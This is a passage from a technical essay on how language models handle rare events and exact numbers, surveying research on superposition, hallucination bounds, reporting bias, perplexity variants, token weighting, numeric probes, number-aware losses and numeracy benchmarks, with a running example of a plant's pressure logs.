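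A third feature changes this, because one number has only two directions, positive and negative. The network has to drop one of the three features. Dropping feature i adds about Iᵢpᵢ/3 to the loss, so the loss rises least when the network drops the feature with the smallest product of importance and frequency. If the features are equally important, that is the rarest one.

*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) analyses a version of the model in which features differ in frequency, and also finds a regime in which the network drops some of them. Badhe and colleagues cite theoretical work in which interference mostly affects low-frequency features. So a rare feature may still be represented but be hard to read, which would fit the earlier finding that sparse autoencoders recover mainly the most frequent features.

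In a language model, a feature's importance in this sense, I, is how much it helps to predict text. A feature for explosions could have a low I even though explosions matter greatly to people. However, Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their results extend to real networks. A real model also does not need a separate explosion feature if it can combine common features for pressure, heat and confinement.

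### Underestimated sentences

To measure whether a model underestimates rare text, an experimenter has to know the true probabilities, which nobody does for natural language. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, got around this by using one language model as the truth. They trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as an artificial language, in which they could calculate the probability of any sentence exactly. They then trained new models on a million sentences of this language and tested them on 500,000 others. With p_M for a new model's probability and p_L for the true one, the error on a sentence x is

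error(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_L(x)

Transformers and LSTMs both underestimated the probability of test sentences, especially rarer ones. After about five passes over its training sentences, a medium-sized GPT-2 model assigned almost exactly the right probabilities to them, both rare and common. With 30 million fresh sentences, the error on the test set fell and then levelled off.

LeBrun and colleagues also randomly swapped, deleted, inserted or replaced tokens in the test sentences, making up to 30 changes per sentence. The model gave these damaged sentences too much probability, at the expense of unusual but well-formed ones.

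Part of the main result is true by definition. Averaged over sentences from the true language, error(x) is minus the model's excess loss, so any imperfect model will underestimate the probability of these sentences on average. The trend with rarity is more informative, though sentence length may explain some of it, because long sentences are usually less probable and small errors on each token add up.

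The experiment is four years old and used small models, but the test favoured them because the language came from the same kind of network that had to learn it. The errors were worse when the artificial language was more predictable. If that carries over to real text, they could be worse for a repetitive plant log than for the open web. However, a rare sentence in the experiment is just an unlikely string of words, and nearly all such strings are harmless.

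### Rare words and specialised knowledge

*LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) tests what models have learned about rare words. It takes pairs of sentences, such as "The cat is sleeping on the mat" and "The boat is sailing on the sea", and swaps their key words. A model passes if it assigns higher probability to the original sentences than to the swapped ones. Other parts of the test swap inflections, such as "sleep" and "sleeping", or break grammatical agreement. The test groups the key words by how often they occur in the training text, from never (for some inflections) to more than 512 times.

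One study tested 16 models of about 150 million parameters, half trained on 10 million words and half on 100 million. Accuracy was lower for rare words than for frequent ones, by about 21 percentage points in the models trained on 10 million words and about 16 points in those trained on 100 million. On the part of the test that covers meaning, where guessing would score 50%, the drops were 32 and 29 points. Several of the models had trained by filling in masked words, so the problem isn't specific to next-token prediction.

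Models trained on the larger corpus also did better on words that had occurred the same number of times, so they must have learned something about rare words from the rest of the text. By the same reasoning, a model may know more about explosions than you would expect from how often they appear in its corpus.

In their survey, Badhe and colleagues report similar gaps in specialised knowledge. In one medical study they cite, open-source models missed about 60% of rare diseases even when the prompt described the relevant signs. The signs were in the prompt, so the models either hadn't learned the link to the disease or didn't use it. They also cite evidence that larger models lose less rare knowledge.

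A model can assign a rare token the right probability and still never produce it, because the program that chooses tokens may discard improbable ones. Nucleus sampling, a common method, keeps the most probable next tokens until their probabilities add up to, say, 95%, and discards the rest. If "explosion" has a correct probability of one in 10,000, it will usually be discarded. Someone who estimated the risk by generating a million continuations and counting explosions might find none, even though the model's probability was accurate.

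### Facts seen only once

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) links rare facts to hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. Its three-step argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that can't be worked out from any pattern.

The number of people who appear only once in the training data gives an estimate of how many are missing from it. Suppose that in 20% of training statements about birthdays, the person appears nowhere else in the data. Then, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing, we can estimate that about 20% of further statements from the same source will concern people the model has never seen. The model can only guess those people's birthdays, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Training also pushes it to state birthdays about as often as they appear in the corpus, so it guesses when it should say "I don't know".

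For N training statements, Kalai and colleagues prove that with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of statements about people who appear once, E is the number of possible wrong answers (364), and δ measures miscalibration. For all the answers to which the model gives more than a certain probability, δ is the difference between their total probability according to the model and their total in the training distribution. If the totals differ, multiplying all those probabilities by the same factor and renormalising would lower the loss, so a model at a minimum of the cross-entropy loss should have a δ close to zero.

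With 100 million statements, s = 0.2 and δ = 0, the bound is about 18%. With 10,000 statements, the third term alone is about 0.9, so the bound is useless. For large N, Kalai and colleagues also give a calibrated method whose error rate is at most about s, so the bound can't be improved much.

In the proof, the model's errors come from facts it never saw in training. The proof uses the facts that appeared once only to estimate how many unseen facts there are. The model may remember the facts it saw once perfectly.

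Empirical support is looser than the formula suggests. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tests an earlier version of the bound, from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Effect sizes varied so much with the model and the data that the study relies only on the general relationship between single occurrences, miscalibration and hallucination. *Innovation* (2026) notes that one form of the earlier bound is uninformative once the corpus is large compared with the number of statements it leaves out.

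The theorem applies to any method of fitting a probability distribution to text, not just next-token prediction. It applies only to base models, because post-training can teach a model to admit uncertainty. Unlike a birthday, an explosion has physical causes that ordinary engineering texts describe, so a model could predict a kind of explosion that no text had reported. The theorem is more relevant to questions such as which batch of valves left the factory with a faulty seal.

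### Frequency in text and frequency in the world

So far, the true probability has meant the probability that a word comes next in the text, which can be very different from the probability that something happens. Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), questioned the common assumption that people write about events as often as the events occur. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) repeats one of their examples, that news reports mention plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, though motorcycle crashes may be more common.

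Suppose one shift in 10,000 ends in an explosion, which leads to 100 news articles, while one ordinary shift in 1,000 gets a single article. Then 10,000 shifts produce 100 articles about the explosion and roughly 10 about ordinary shifts. A model that matched these articles perfectly would assign a 91% probability to an explosion in an article about a shift. Training on more text of the same kind would only make the model more confident.

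Dangerous events may therefore be overrepresented in training text, while the uneventful days between them are missing. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) suggests that this is why models are better at telling possible events from impossible ones than likely events from unlikely ones. People write about unlikely events because they are interesting, but hardly ever about impossible ones.

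Colour is a convenient test of reporting bias because experimenters can ask people for the right answer. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) compared the colours mentioned in texts with people's judgements. On most measures, the match was worse for objects with a single typical colour, which people have little reason to mention. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) reported that small models repeatedly exaggerated the bias in their training text, but very large ones could overcome some of it. These models are now old, but the result shows that a model doesn't have to copy the frequencies in its corpus when other text gives it better evidence.

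Whether training text overstates or understates how often explosions happen at a plant probably depends on the kind of document. News reports mention explosions too often, while a company's routine logs may mention them too rarely, especially if nobody records near misses. Accident reports describe the warning signs that came before an explosion, but few people write about the same signs when nothing goes wrong. A model could learn from such reports what an explosion looks like and still misjudge how often a given alarm leads to one. Tests for rare events should therefore look for overestimates as well as underestimates.

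### Scoring rare cases separately

An average loss hides most errors on rare tokens. Suppose two models both have a loss of 2.30 nats on 99.9% of tokens, but on the remaining 0.1%, one has a loss of 6 nats and the other 9. The second model gives those rare tokens about one-twentieth of the probability that the first does, but its overall perplexity is 10.04 compared with 10.01.

The simplest remedy is to report a separate score for each frequency band, as Algayres and colleagues do. In their results, models differed more on rare words than on common ones, so an overall score hides the cases where the choice of model matters most. But frequency alone won't identify the dangerous cases, because most rare words are names, typing errors and technical terms. A plant operator would need a separate score for each kind of event, such as pressure alarms and gas leaks, with enough test examples of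 each. Estimating how often a model produces a rare output is a separate problem.

Another approach calculates perplexity only on selected key tokens. *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (2024) introduced LongPPL, which picks tokens that depend on distant text. A reference model predicts each token twice, once with the full context and once with only a nearby chunk. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) describes the two conditions for a key token: the full context must clearly lower the reference model's loss on it, and the loss with full context must not remain high. If a log recorded a shut valve ten pages ago, the word "shut" in "The valve is still shut" could meet both. LongPPL is then

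LongPPL = exp(average loss on the key tokens)

There is good evidence that LongPPL works for its intended purpose. It had a correlation of −0.96 with scores on a long-context benchmark, where −1 would be a perfect match because lower perplexity is better. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) cites several studies in which ordinary perplexity on long texts failed to predict how well models understood them. In *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026), a change to the position codes of Llama 2 7B cut its perplexity on long arithmetic problems from over 100 to 4.39, but the paper warns that this doesn't necessarily mean the model can solve them.

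Ordinary perplexity can still be informative on shorter texts. Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, fine-tuned a Gemma 3 model on solutions to maths problems written in 14 styles and tested which measures predicted its accuracy. Styles with lower perplexity under the original model tended to give higher accuracy after fine-tuning, with a rank correlation of 0.82. LongPPL, by contrast, can be unstable when a text has few key tokens. The 2026 paper on hybrid architectures skips texts with fewer than 10 because their scores were sometimes extremely large.

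LongPPL has a bigger drawback for rare events. Its second condition excludes tokens that the reference model predicts poorly even with the full context, and the first word of an unexpected accident is likely to be one of them. The method also can't select a token whose connection to earlier text the reference model has never learned. It is therefore better suited to testing whether a model retains earlier details, such as the valve, than whether it can predict the explosion.

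Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove that averaging loss over tokens can hide an error. If a transformer can confidently copy a string of zeros of any length, it will fail to copy a long enough string of zeros that ends in a 1, because it can't distinguish that string from one containing only zeros. This failure is closely related to the representational collapse described earlier. If the model gives each of 999 zeros a probability of 0.999 and the final 1 a probability of 0.01, its average loss is only about 0.0056 nats, although its copy is wrong. As the string gets longer, both the average loss and the gradient that could correct the mistake approach zero. Experiments with a small transformer and with Gemma 3 4B showed the same trend, though the Gemma results were noisy.

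Veličković and colleagues agree that LongPPL would avoid much of this averaging, but they also object to using perplexity on individual answers. A model that chooses between two answers, always gives its choice a probability of 0.99 and is right 90% of the time has an average loss of 0.47 nats. A model that always gives its choice a probability of 0.85 and is right 85% of the time has an average loss of 0.42 nats, so the less accurate model has the lower perplexity. Preferring that model may be reasonable when the question is whether a plant is about to explode, because a wrong answer given with 99% confidence could persuade an operator to ignore other evidence.

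### Giving some tokens more weight

If developers know which tokens matter, they can also count them more heavily in training. Helm, Daheim and Gurevych (2025), in *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling*, use the loss

L = −Σ wᵢ log p(xᵢ | x_<i)

where ordinary training sets every weight wᵢ to 1. Like LongPPL, they compare a prediction from a long context with one from a short context, and they give a token more weight the more the two differ. In *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, for example, the character Melquíades reappears after about 10,000 tokens without a mention. A model that can look back far enough finds his name easier to predict, so the first token of the name gets a high weight.

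They tested this while extending the context of Llama 3 8B from about 8,000 tokens to 32,000. One version kept only the highest-scoring tokens and ignored the rest. The model that provided the short-context predictions was either the model in training or a frozen copy of the original:

| Weights | Average on long-context tests | MMLU (general knowledge, short questions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All equal | 67.12 | 63.44 |
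| Highest-scoring tokens only, model in training | 68.45 | 60.24 |
| Highest-scoring tokens only, frozen copy | 67.73 | 63.73 |

The first weighting raised scores on long texts by 1.3 points but lowered scores on general knowledge by 3.2. The second raised long-text scores by about half as much without lowering general-knowledge scores, but it requires a second model in memory or an extra pass over the data. These experiments targeted distant context, so they show that weighting can change what a model learns, but not that it would improve knowledge of rare dangers.

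Weighting rare outcomes also distorts the model's probabilities. If every "explosion" counts w times and other words count once, the loss is lowest at

q = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

For p = 10⁻⁴ and w = 100, this gives q ≈ 0.0099. The model would expect explosions about 100 times too often, as if every accident report appeared 100 times in the corpus. Anyone who knows the weight can correct this by dividing the odds by 100. The correction would be much harder in a real corpus, with different weights on many kinds of token. Helm and colleagues note that equal weights would be the right choice if data were unlimited.

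A developer can avoid this distortion by basing each prediction's weight in the loss only on the text before it. For instance, every prediction that follows a pressure alarm could count 100 times, whether the next entry records an explosion or a false alarm. The true probabilities would still minimise the loss, and training would more strongly favour devoting capacity to those situations. The developer would have to know in advance which situations are dangerous, and the training text would still need to include the false alarms.

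## Exact numbers

Whether a model keeps a gauge reading of 148 exactly depends first on its tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. The tokeniser may leave 148 whole or split it. Most tokenisers get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a corpus. Without a special rule for digits, the splits follow frequency instead of place value. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) gives the example of a tokeniser that keeps 12345 as one token but splits 12346 into 123 and 46.

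Many newer tokenisers split numbers more regularly. Llama 3 has a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999, while Gemma and Qwen use one token per digit. In both schemes, a token doesn't specify its own place value. If a tokeniser groups digits in threes from the left, for example, 1480 becomes 148 and 0, and the token 148 stands for 1,480 rather than 148. The model has to infer the place value from the tokens that follow.

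The number of written digits also affects the hidden states. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, measured the distances between the states for nearby numbers in six models. Numbers on opposite sides of 10 were further apart than their sizes would predict, and the effect was stronger at 100 and absent at 15. The effect at 10 appeared even in Llama 3, where 9 and 10 are one token each, so a change in the number of tokens can't be the only cause.

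### A loss that ignores distance

Suppose a model writes one digit per token and the correct next digit is 7. It gives 7 a probability of 0.6 and puts the other 0.4 on a single wrong digit, either 6 or 1:

| Wrong digit | Cross-entropy loss | Expected digit | Squared error of the expected digit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 0.511 nats | 6.6 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.511 nats | 4.6 | 5.76 |

The loss is −ln 0.6 in both rows because cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct token. It doesn't measure how far the wrong digits are from the correct one.

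Next-token loss also ignores a digit's position in the number. *MOMATUNE* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 0.4271. Adding 1 to the first decimal digit changes the value by 23.4%, and adding 1 to the fourth changes it by 0.0234%. Each change replaces one token, so the loss is the same if the model is equally confident in either mistake.

However, a model can learn how close numbers are to each other without a loss that measures distance, provided the training text contains enough patterns that reflect it. For example, if a gauge that reads 148 usually reads 147, 148 or 149 a minute later, the model minimizes its loss by giving those three values most of the probability.

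Lyu and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model. They changed one digit in a record of measurements and measured how far the model's average final hidden state moved. At first, changing the first decimal digit moved it only 2.08 times as far as changing the fourth. They then trained the model on such records with ordinary next-token prediction, shuffling the order of the fields, and the ratio rose to 17.82. The ratio need not reach 1,000, the true ratio of the two changes. The improvement came from training on different data with the same loss, which ignores the place value of digits.

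The same kind of training also made the model better at filling in a missing measurement. Its average score over eight datasets, based mainly on how often it came within 10% of the true value, rose from 0.106 to 0.401. Before this training, the model did worse than always guessing the median for that measurement, which scored 0.212.

### Waves, digits and logarithms

Researchers have found three patterns in the way models represent numbers. In a sinusoidal encoding, a number n sets the angle of several "clock hands" that turn at different speeds. The hand with period T is at the point

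(cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T))

For n = 148, a hand with period 10 has made 14 full turns and stands at 288°, which gives the last digit, 8. A hand with period 1,000 stands at about 53°, which gives the approximate size. Going from 148 to 149 moves the first hand by 36° and the second by only 0.36°, so the fast hand is better for distinguishing neighbouring numbers. The slow hand is needed to distinguish 148 from 948, because the fast hand stands at 288° for both.

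The second pattern is a separate code for each decimal digit. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) summarises Levy and Geva's (2025) finding that models arrange the ten values of each digit in a circle. With this code alone, 148 is closer to 948, which differs in one digit, than to 150, which differs in two. The circle for the last digit is the same as a clock hand with period 10, so this pattern overlaps with the first.

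The third is approximate size on a logarithmic scale, where equal ratios take up equal distances. On this scale, the distance between 148 and 150 is about a fiftieth of the distance between 1 and 2. Cacioli compared the hidden states for 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000. At the layers of Llama 3 8B where the fit was best, differences between the numbers' logarithms explained 83 to 88% of the variation in distance between states, while differences between the numbers themselves explained 14 to 32%.

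Cacioli connects this to how often numbers occur in text. In 500,000 web documents, the frequency of a whole number n fell roughly as n^(−0.77), so a number ten times as large was about one-sixth as common. A system with limited precision does best to use most of it on common values, which for frequencies like these leads to an approximately logarithmic scale.

This could make exact values harder to read, since large numbers get crowded together. But the 26 numbers above don't test exactness well, because every one from 10 up ends in 0 or 5. A representation can also combine a logarithmic scale for overall size with waves for exact digits. Distances then mostly reflect size, but a suitable probe can still read the last digit.

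The strongest pattern is also not necessarily the one the model uses. When Cacioli shifted hidden states in early layers along the direction for size, the effect on comparisons was 4.1 times that of random shifts. The ratio was only 1.2 in later layers, where the logarithmic pattern was clearest.

### Reading exact values

Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) show in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* that early probes recovered numbers only roughly because the probes were flawed. Many researchers had concluded that the representations were imprecise. The study covers the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999 in models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families, all of which have one token for each of these numbers.

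Simply telling the 1,000 embeddings apart would prove little, because a lookup table could match each to its number. Kadlčík and colleagues set a harder test. They trained a probe on some of the numbers and asked it to identify others whose embeddings it had never seen. Their probe gives every candidate number a score:

scores = (W_out S)ᵀ (W_in x)

Here x is the embedding, and W_in reduces it to 100 values. S is a fixed table of sines and cosines for each candidate from 0 to 999, and W_out maps each candidate's entries to 100 values as well. The probe predicts the candidate whose values best match the embedding's. Since the table covers every candidate, what the probe learns from 147 and 149 can also help it recognise 148.

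This probe was almost perfectly accurate for nearly every model. It was never right when the embeddings were shuffled or replaced by random vectors, so it couldn't have produced the answers by itself. Probes for a linear or logarithmic scale did consistently worse.

OLMo 2 32B was the exception. Its embeddings showed little of the wave pattern, and the probe did badly on them, yet the model made errors on only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions. It must have represented the numbers accurately in some other form. As with the colour labels in Othello, the probe's failure did not mean that the model lacked the information.

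Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) extended the method beyond embeddings in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*. They ran six models on ordinary sentences containing times, medical measurements, recipes and sums, and probed the hidden state at each number after every layer. The probe again had to identify numbers missing from its training data. Its accuracy was above 80% in nearly all cases and above 90% in most, with the weakest results mainly in the first and last layers. Probes trained on all layers but one were close to 100% accurate on the missing layer when that layer was an intermediate one. So the models represent numbers in much the same way through most of the computation.

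In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, probes trained on artificial sums did poorly on ordinary sentences, but probes trained on ordinary sentences worked on both. A probe for reading gauge values from a plant's log would therefore need to be trained on realistic logs.

Longer numbers are harder to read from a single position. In Llama 3, the number 148,205,731,660 takes four tokens. Štefánik and colleagues tried to read a number's earlier tokens from the hidden state at its last token. In the 1-billion-parameter model, they could read the token just before the last one 99% of the time. Accuracy fell quickly for numbers longer than three tokens, and was close to zero for the fifth token back. This is a limit on what their probe could find in one hidden state. The model could still use attention to reach the hidden states of the earlier tokens.

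### Comparing 5.7 × 10² with 580

*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) examines whether models use the numbers they represent. The researchers asked seven open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" They also trained linear probes on the models' hidden states to predict the logarithm of each number.

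The best probe for Mistral 7B had a median relative error of 2.3% on these artificial questions and 19.06% on numbers in scientific papers. For a gauge reading of 148, those would be errors of about 3 and 28. These figures measure one linear probe, so the model may well retain the numbers more precisely. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that papers use numbers in many different roles, which the model might store in different directions. The 2.3% figure also overstates how accurate the probe would be on other kinds of questions, because it had adapted to one kind. A probe trained on ordinary decimals did much worse on scientific notation, and vice versa.

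Comparing two such estimates works badly when the numbers are close. If they differed by less than about 15%, choosing the larger estimate was no better than guessing. A separate linear probe, trained on the hidden state at the end of the question to say directly which number was larger, was right over 90% of the time in every open-weight model. The models' own answers were right only 50 to 70% of the time:

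| Model | Own answer | Probe | Own answer after fine-tuning | Own answer after fine-tuning with probe loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 50.0% | 96.4% | 95.7% | 99.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.1% | 94.8% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.0% | 98.9% | 96.2% | 99.0% |

The gap shows that a model can answer wrongly even when its representations contain the number. But it probably overstates how much the models encode and can't use in an answer, because the probe learned from many labelled comparisons, while the models saw one worked example in the prompt. Mistral and Llama 2 nearly always named the second number, whatever its value, so they had barely picked up the task. More examples in the prompt helped, and fine-tuning raised the average across all seven models from 57.3% to 91.6%.

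The last column shows an attempt to improve the representation itself. During fine-tuning, Yuchi and colleagues added the loss of a comparison probe to the usual loss:

L = L_token + 0.02 · L_probe

The researchers then trained the models by gradient descent to make the comparison easier for the probe to read. Average accuracy rose by another 3.2 points, to 94.8%, although Llama 3.1 got slightly worse. Better representations may have caused the better answers, but the researchers didn't edit the hidden states to check whether the answers depended on them.

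Larger models made fewer mistakes. GPT-4.1, which answers without first writing out its reasoning, got 94.2% right. Yuchi and colleagues report that models were 100% accurate when both numbers were in the same notation, so the difficulty came mainly from mixing notations.

### A digit that seems to disappear

In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Shalev Merin (2026) tested a standard probe on Ouro-1.4B, a "looped" transformer that runs the same layers up to four times, using school maths problems. The probe read a digit perfectly at the digit's own token. One token later it was right about half the time, and only early in the first loop. From three tokens after the digit onward, it did no better than chance.

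To test whether the model had dropped the digit, Shalev Merin used minimal pairs, which are prompts that differ in only one token. For example, a question about a tank that holds 148 litres could have ten versions, one for each whole number from 140 to 149. The versions are otherwise identical, so any difference between their hidden states at a later position must come from the last digit.

Suppose the hidden state at the end of the question is approximately

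h = c(question) + v(digit)

where c is the part due to the question's wording and v the part due to the digit. Averaging over the ten versions and subtracting the average from each removes c, because it's the same in all of them. What remains depends only on the digit. A probe can then learn the digit's code from some questions and look for it in others.

Shalev Merin did this with 137 sets of ten prompts, based on 77 questions. At the last token of the prompt, the minimal-pair probe identified the digit in 92 to 97% of cases and the standard probe in 15 to 23%. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. In the other three models, including two ordinary Qwen transformers, the minimal-pair probe averaged 79 to 88%, and the standard probe never exceeded 27%.

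The digit was present in the hidden state but had only a small effect on it. In Ouro-1.4B, the hidden states for the ten versions of a question were spread only 5 to 7% as widely as those for different questions. A standard probe is given one prompt at a time, so this small signal is hard to separate from the much larger differences in wording. More training data helped somewhat, but even with over 45,000 questions, the best such probe reached only 52%.

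The minimal-pair probe can't replace a standard one. It needs other versions of the prompt to compare, so it shows that a digit is present but not how to read it from a single new log. An irrelevant number or colour word added to the question left an equally clear trace at the last token, so a probe that successfully predicts a sum may be combining traces of the two numbers in the question rather than finding a sum the model has calculated.

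Even if the last token's hidden states had held no information about the digit, the model could still have used the digit by attending back to its own token, as some models did with the first rhyme word of a couplet. Shalev Merin tested this in Qwen2.5-7B with two-step, single-digit sums that the model answered directly. One experiment replaced the hidden states at a digit's own token, at every layer, with those from a problem with a different digit. This changed the answer as predicted in 88 to 90% of pairs. Replacing the states at all five positions between the equation and the token just before the answer changed it as predicted in only 0.2 to 0.3%.

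Those pairs had equal answers, so the second result doesn't rule out that the intermediate positions carried a finished answer. In pairs with different answers, replacing the five positions changed the model's answer about 8% of the time, compared with over 99% for replacing the digit's own token. The model therefore got nearly all the information it needed from the digits' own tokens, which stopped affecting the answer only after layer 23 of 28. This is one model on very simple problems, but it shows that a probe's failure to find a number a few tokens later is weak evidence that the model has lost it.

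### Losses designed for numbers

Several researchers have tried to fix the digit-blind loss by adding a penalty to it. Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *DEL*, compare two existing methods with their own. Let g be the true digit and p(v) the probability of digit v, rescaled so that the ten digits sum to 1. Each method adds one of these penalties to the ordinary loss, multiplied by a constant:

- Number token loss: Σ p(v) · |v − g|
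- DIST² loss: the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from a target distribution that gives most probability to g and some to nearby digits
- Digit entropy loss: Σ u · p(v) · B(v)

Number token loss is the average distance from the true digit, weighted by the probability the model gives each digit. In the earlier example, the penalty is 0.4 when the remaining probability is on 6, and 2.4 when it's on 1. This is safer than penalising the error of the expected digit, because a model that gave 6 and 8 a probability of one half each would have an expected digit of 7, and so no error.

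In digit entropy loss, B(v) treats each digit as a separate yes-or-no question. It is small if the model's score for v is high when v is the true digit, or low when it isn't. The factor u gives more weight to higher places. With the published settings, it is 5 for hundreds, 3 for tens and 1 for units, which understates the real differences in place value. The formula doesn't account for the distance between digits, so swapping the model's scores for two wrong digits, such as 6 and 1, wouldn't change the penalty.

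Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned five models with each loss and tested them on seven sets of maths problems. The average scores were:

| Model | Cross-entropy | Number token loss | DIST² loss | Digit entropy loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeLlama 7B | 45.2% | 47.4% | 47.6% | 49.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 52.8% | 53.8% | 53.1% | 55.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.2% | 55.6% | 54.6% | 56.5% |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.8% | 66.1% |
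| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.3% | 68.8% | 69.2% | 70.6% |

All three penalties helped, but digit entropy loss, which ignores distance, helped most. Adding the distance term from number token loss to a version of digit entropy loss without place weights lowered its average score on Qwen2.5 1.5B from 55.1% to 54.3%. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, number token loss gave slightly more correct answers than cross-entropy (55.1% against 54.0%) but a larger average numerical error on a logarithmic scale (0.78 against 0.72). Digit entropy loss did better than either on both measures, with 57.0% correct and an error of 0.63.

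These results count against the idea that models get numbers wrong mainly because they haven't learned how close numbers are to each other, at least in maths problems. If the correct answer is 148, then 149 is as wrong as 948. Zheng and colleagues add that digits often work as symbols, as in dates and addresses, where closeness means little. The benchmarks also test number representations only indirectly. On four of the seven, the models wrote programs, so a computer did the arithmetic. A distance penalty might be more useful for estimating a gauge reading, where a close answer has some value.

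### Building the waves into the embeddings

Fourier number embeddings change the model's input instead of its loss. Rather than let training find the sinusoidal pattern, a developer represents each number n directly by

(cos(2πn/10), sin(2πn/10), cos(2πn/100), sin(2πn/100), …)

With enough terms and numerical precision, this vector determines every digit. It also represents numbers systematically from the start, including those rare in training text.

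The drawback is that a pretrained model has already learned to work with its own embeddings. Ni argues that changes to number tokens and embeddings mostly suit models trained from scratch. The same applies to xVal, which he also describes. It uses one shared token for all numbers and multiplies that token's embedding by the number's value. This encodes the number's size directly and suits scientific data, but it works poorly for tasks that need exact digits.

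Kadlčík and colleagues found that their probe incorrectly decoded the embeddings of four numbers in Llama 3 1B (0, 4, 977 and 999). They adjusted those embeddings until the probe decoded them correctly. This reduced the model's error rate on additions involving these numbers from 17.6% to 13.0%, and on multiplications from 8.5% to 7.7%.

Štefánik and colleagues did something similar inside the network. When a model was about to give a wrong product or quotient, they moved a hidden state towards the wave pattern for the right one. With the best settings, this corrected up to 30% of errors in multiplication and 42% in division. The method requires knowing the answer in advance, so it can't serve as a remedy, but it shows that the output depends partly on these patterns.

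### Current models on numeracy tests

Language models' best-known numerical error is claiming that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Ni attributes it to tokenisers that treat the digits after each decimal point as a whole number, which can lead a model to compare 11 with 9. This can't explain the error in models that give each digit its own token. Ni lists the error as a current weakness but doesn't report a new test of that pair. In his tests, Claude Opus 4.6 compared decimals with at least 90% accuracy up to much greater lengths than the other models did. This result and the perfect same-notation scores that Yuchi and colleagues found suggest treating the 9.11 error as historical unless someone reproduces it in a current model.

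Ni tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 on Number Cookbook, a benchmark of basic tasks such as adding, comparing, rounding and converting numbers. It covers whole numbers, decimals, fractions and scientific notation. Gemini 3 ran with its reasoning set to the minimum and to a high level. The table gives the share of answers that were exactly right:

| Model | Usual lengths | Longer numbers |
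| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.6% | 40.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3, minimal reasoning | 92.5% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 3, high reasoning | 86.4% | 85.0% |

Scores drop by about 30 points or more in three of the four rows when the numbers get longer. GPT-5.4 still got 65.2% of individual digits right on the longer numbers, so many of its wrong answers were partly correct. High reasoning recovers much of the drop but uses about 21 times as many tokens per question.

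Ni also divided the tasks into those that mainly require representing a number, such as comparison and conversion, and those that require a procedure, such as multiplication. Every model did better on the first group, by an average of 19 percentage points on numbers of the usual lengths and 27 on longer ones. We would expect this gap if models retain numbers well but calculate with them less reliably. However, some of it could reflect difficulty, since a guess is right half the time in a comparison and almost never in a multiplication.

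The rankings are less reliable than the general pattern. On NumericBench, which places numbers in lists and passages of text, GPT-5.4 scored 98.3% on one set of list questions and Claude Opus 4.6 only 33.9%. On GSM-Symbolic, which changes the numbers in school maths problems, Claude scored 75.7% on the main version but 85.5% on a harder one with an extra clause. Such results may reflect the form of the answers, or how the program scored them, more than numeracy. Newer models have also replaced all three.

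None of these benchmarks shows where an error arose. If a model adds two 30-digit numbers and gets one digit wrong, it may have misread an input, attended to the wrong digit or failed to carry a digit. To distinguish these causes, an experimenter could ask the model to copy both numbers before adding them. If the copies were correct but the sum was wrong, that would show that the model still had access to every digit and that the calculation had failed.

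## What written reasoning, tools and reinforcement learning recover

A deployed system can copy two long numbers into its reasoning before adding them, or write a short program that adds them exactly. Findings about pretrained models therefore only partly apply to the systems of 2026. If a probe can't recover the valve's position from a base model's final hidden state, the deployed system may still have the position in a note, look it up with a tool, or have learned to track it in later training.

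### Writing the state down

A piece on the five-position line starts at 3 and moves L, R, R, L, L. To give the piece's final position at once, a model has to combine all five moves within a fixed number of layers. If it writes the position after every move, it produces 2, 3, 4, 3, 2. Each position then depends only on the last one written and a single move, and the model runs all its layers again for every token.

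Writing down the position also removes the reason to merge positions 2, 3 and 4. They allow the same next moves, but they are written as different tokens, so a model that treated them alike would often write the wrong position next. Once the position is in the text, attention can retrieve it for as long as it stays in the context.

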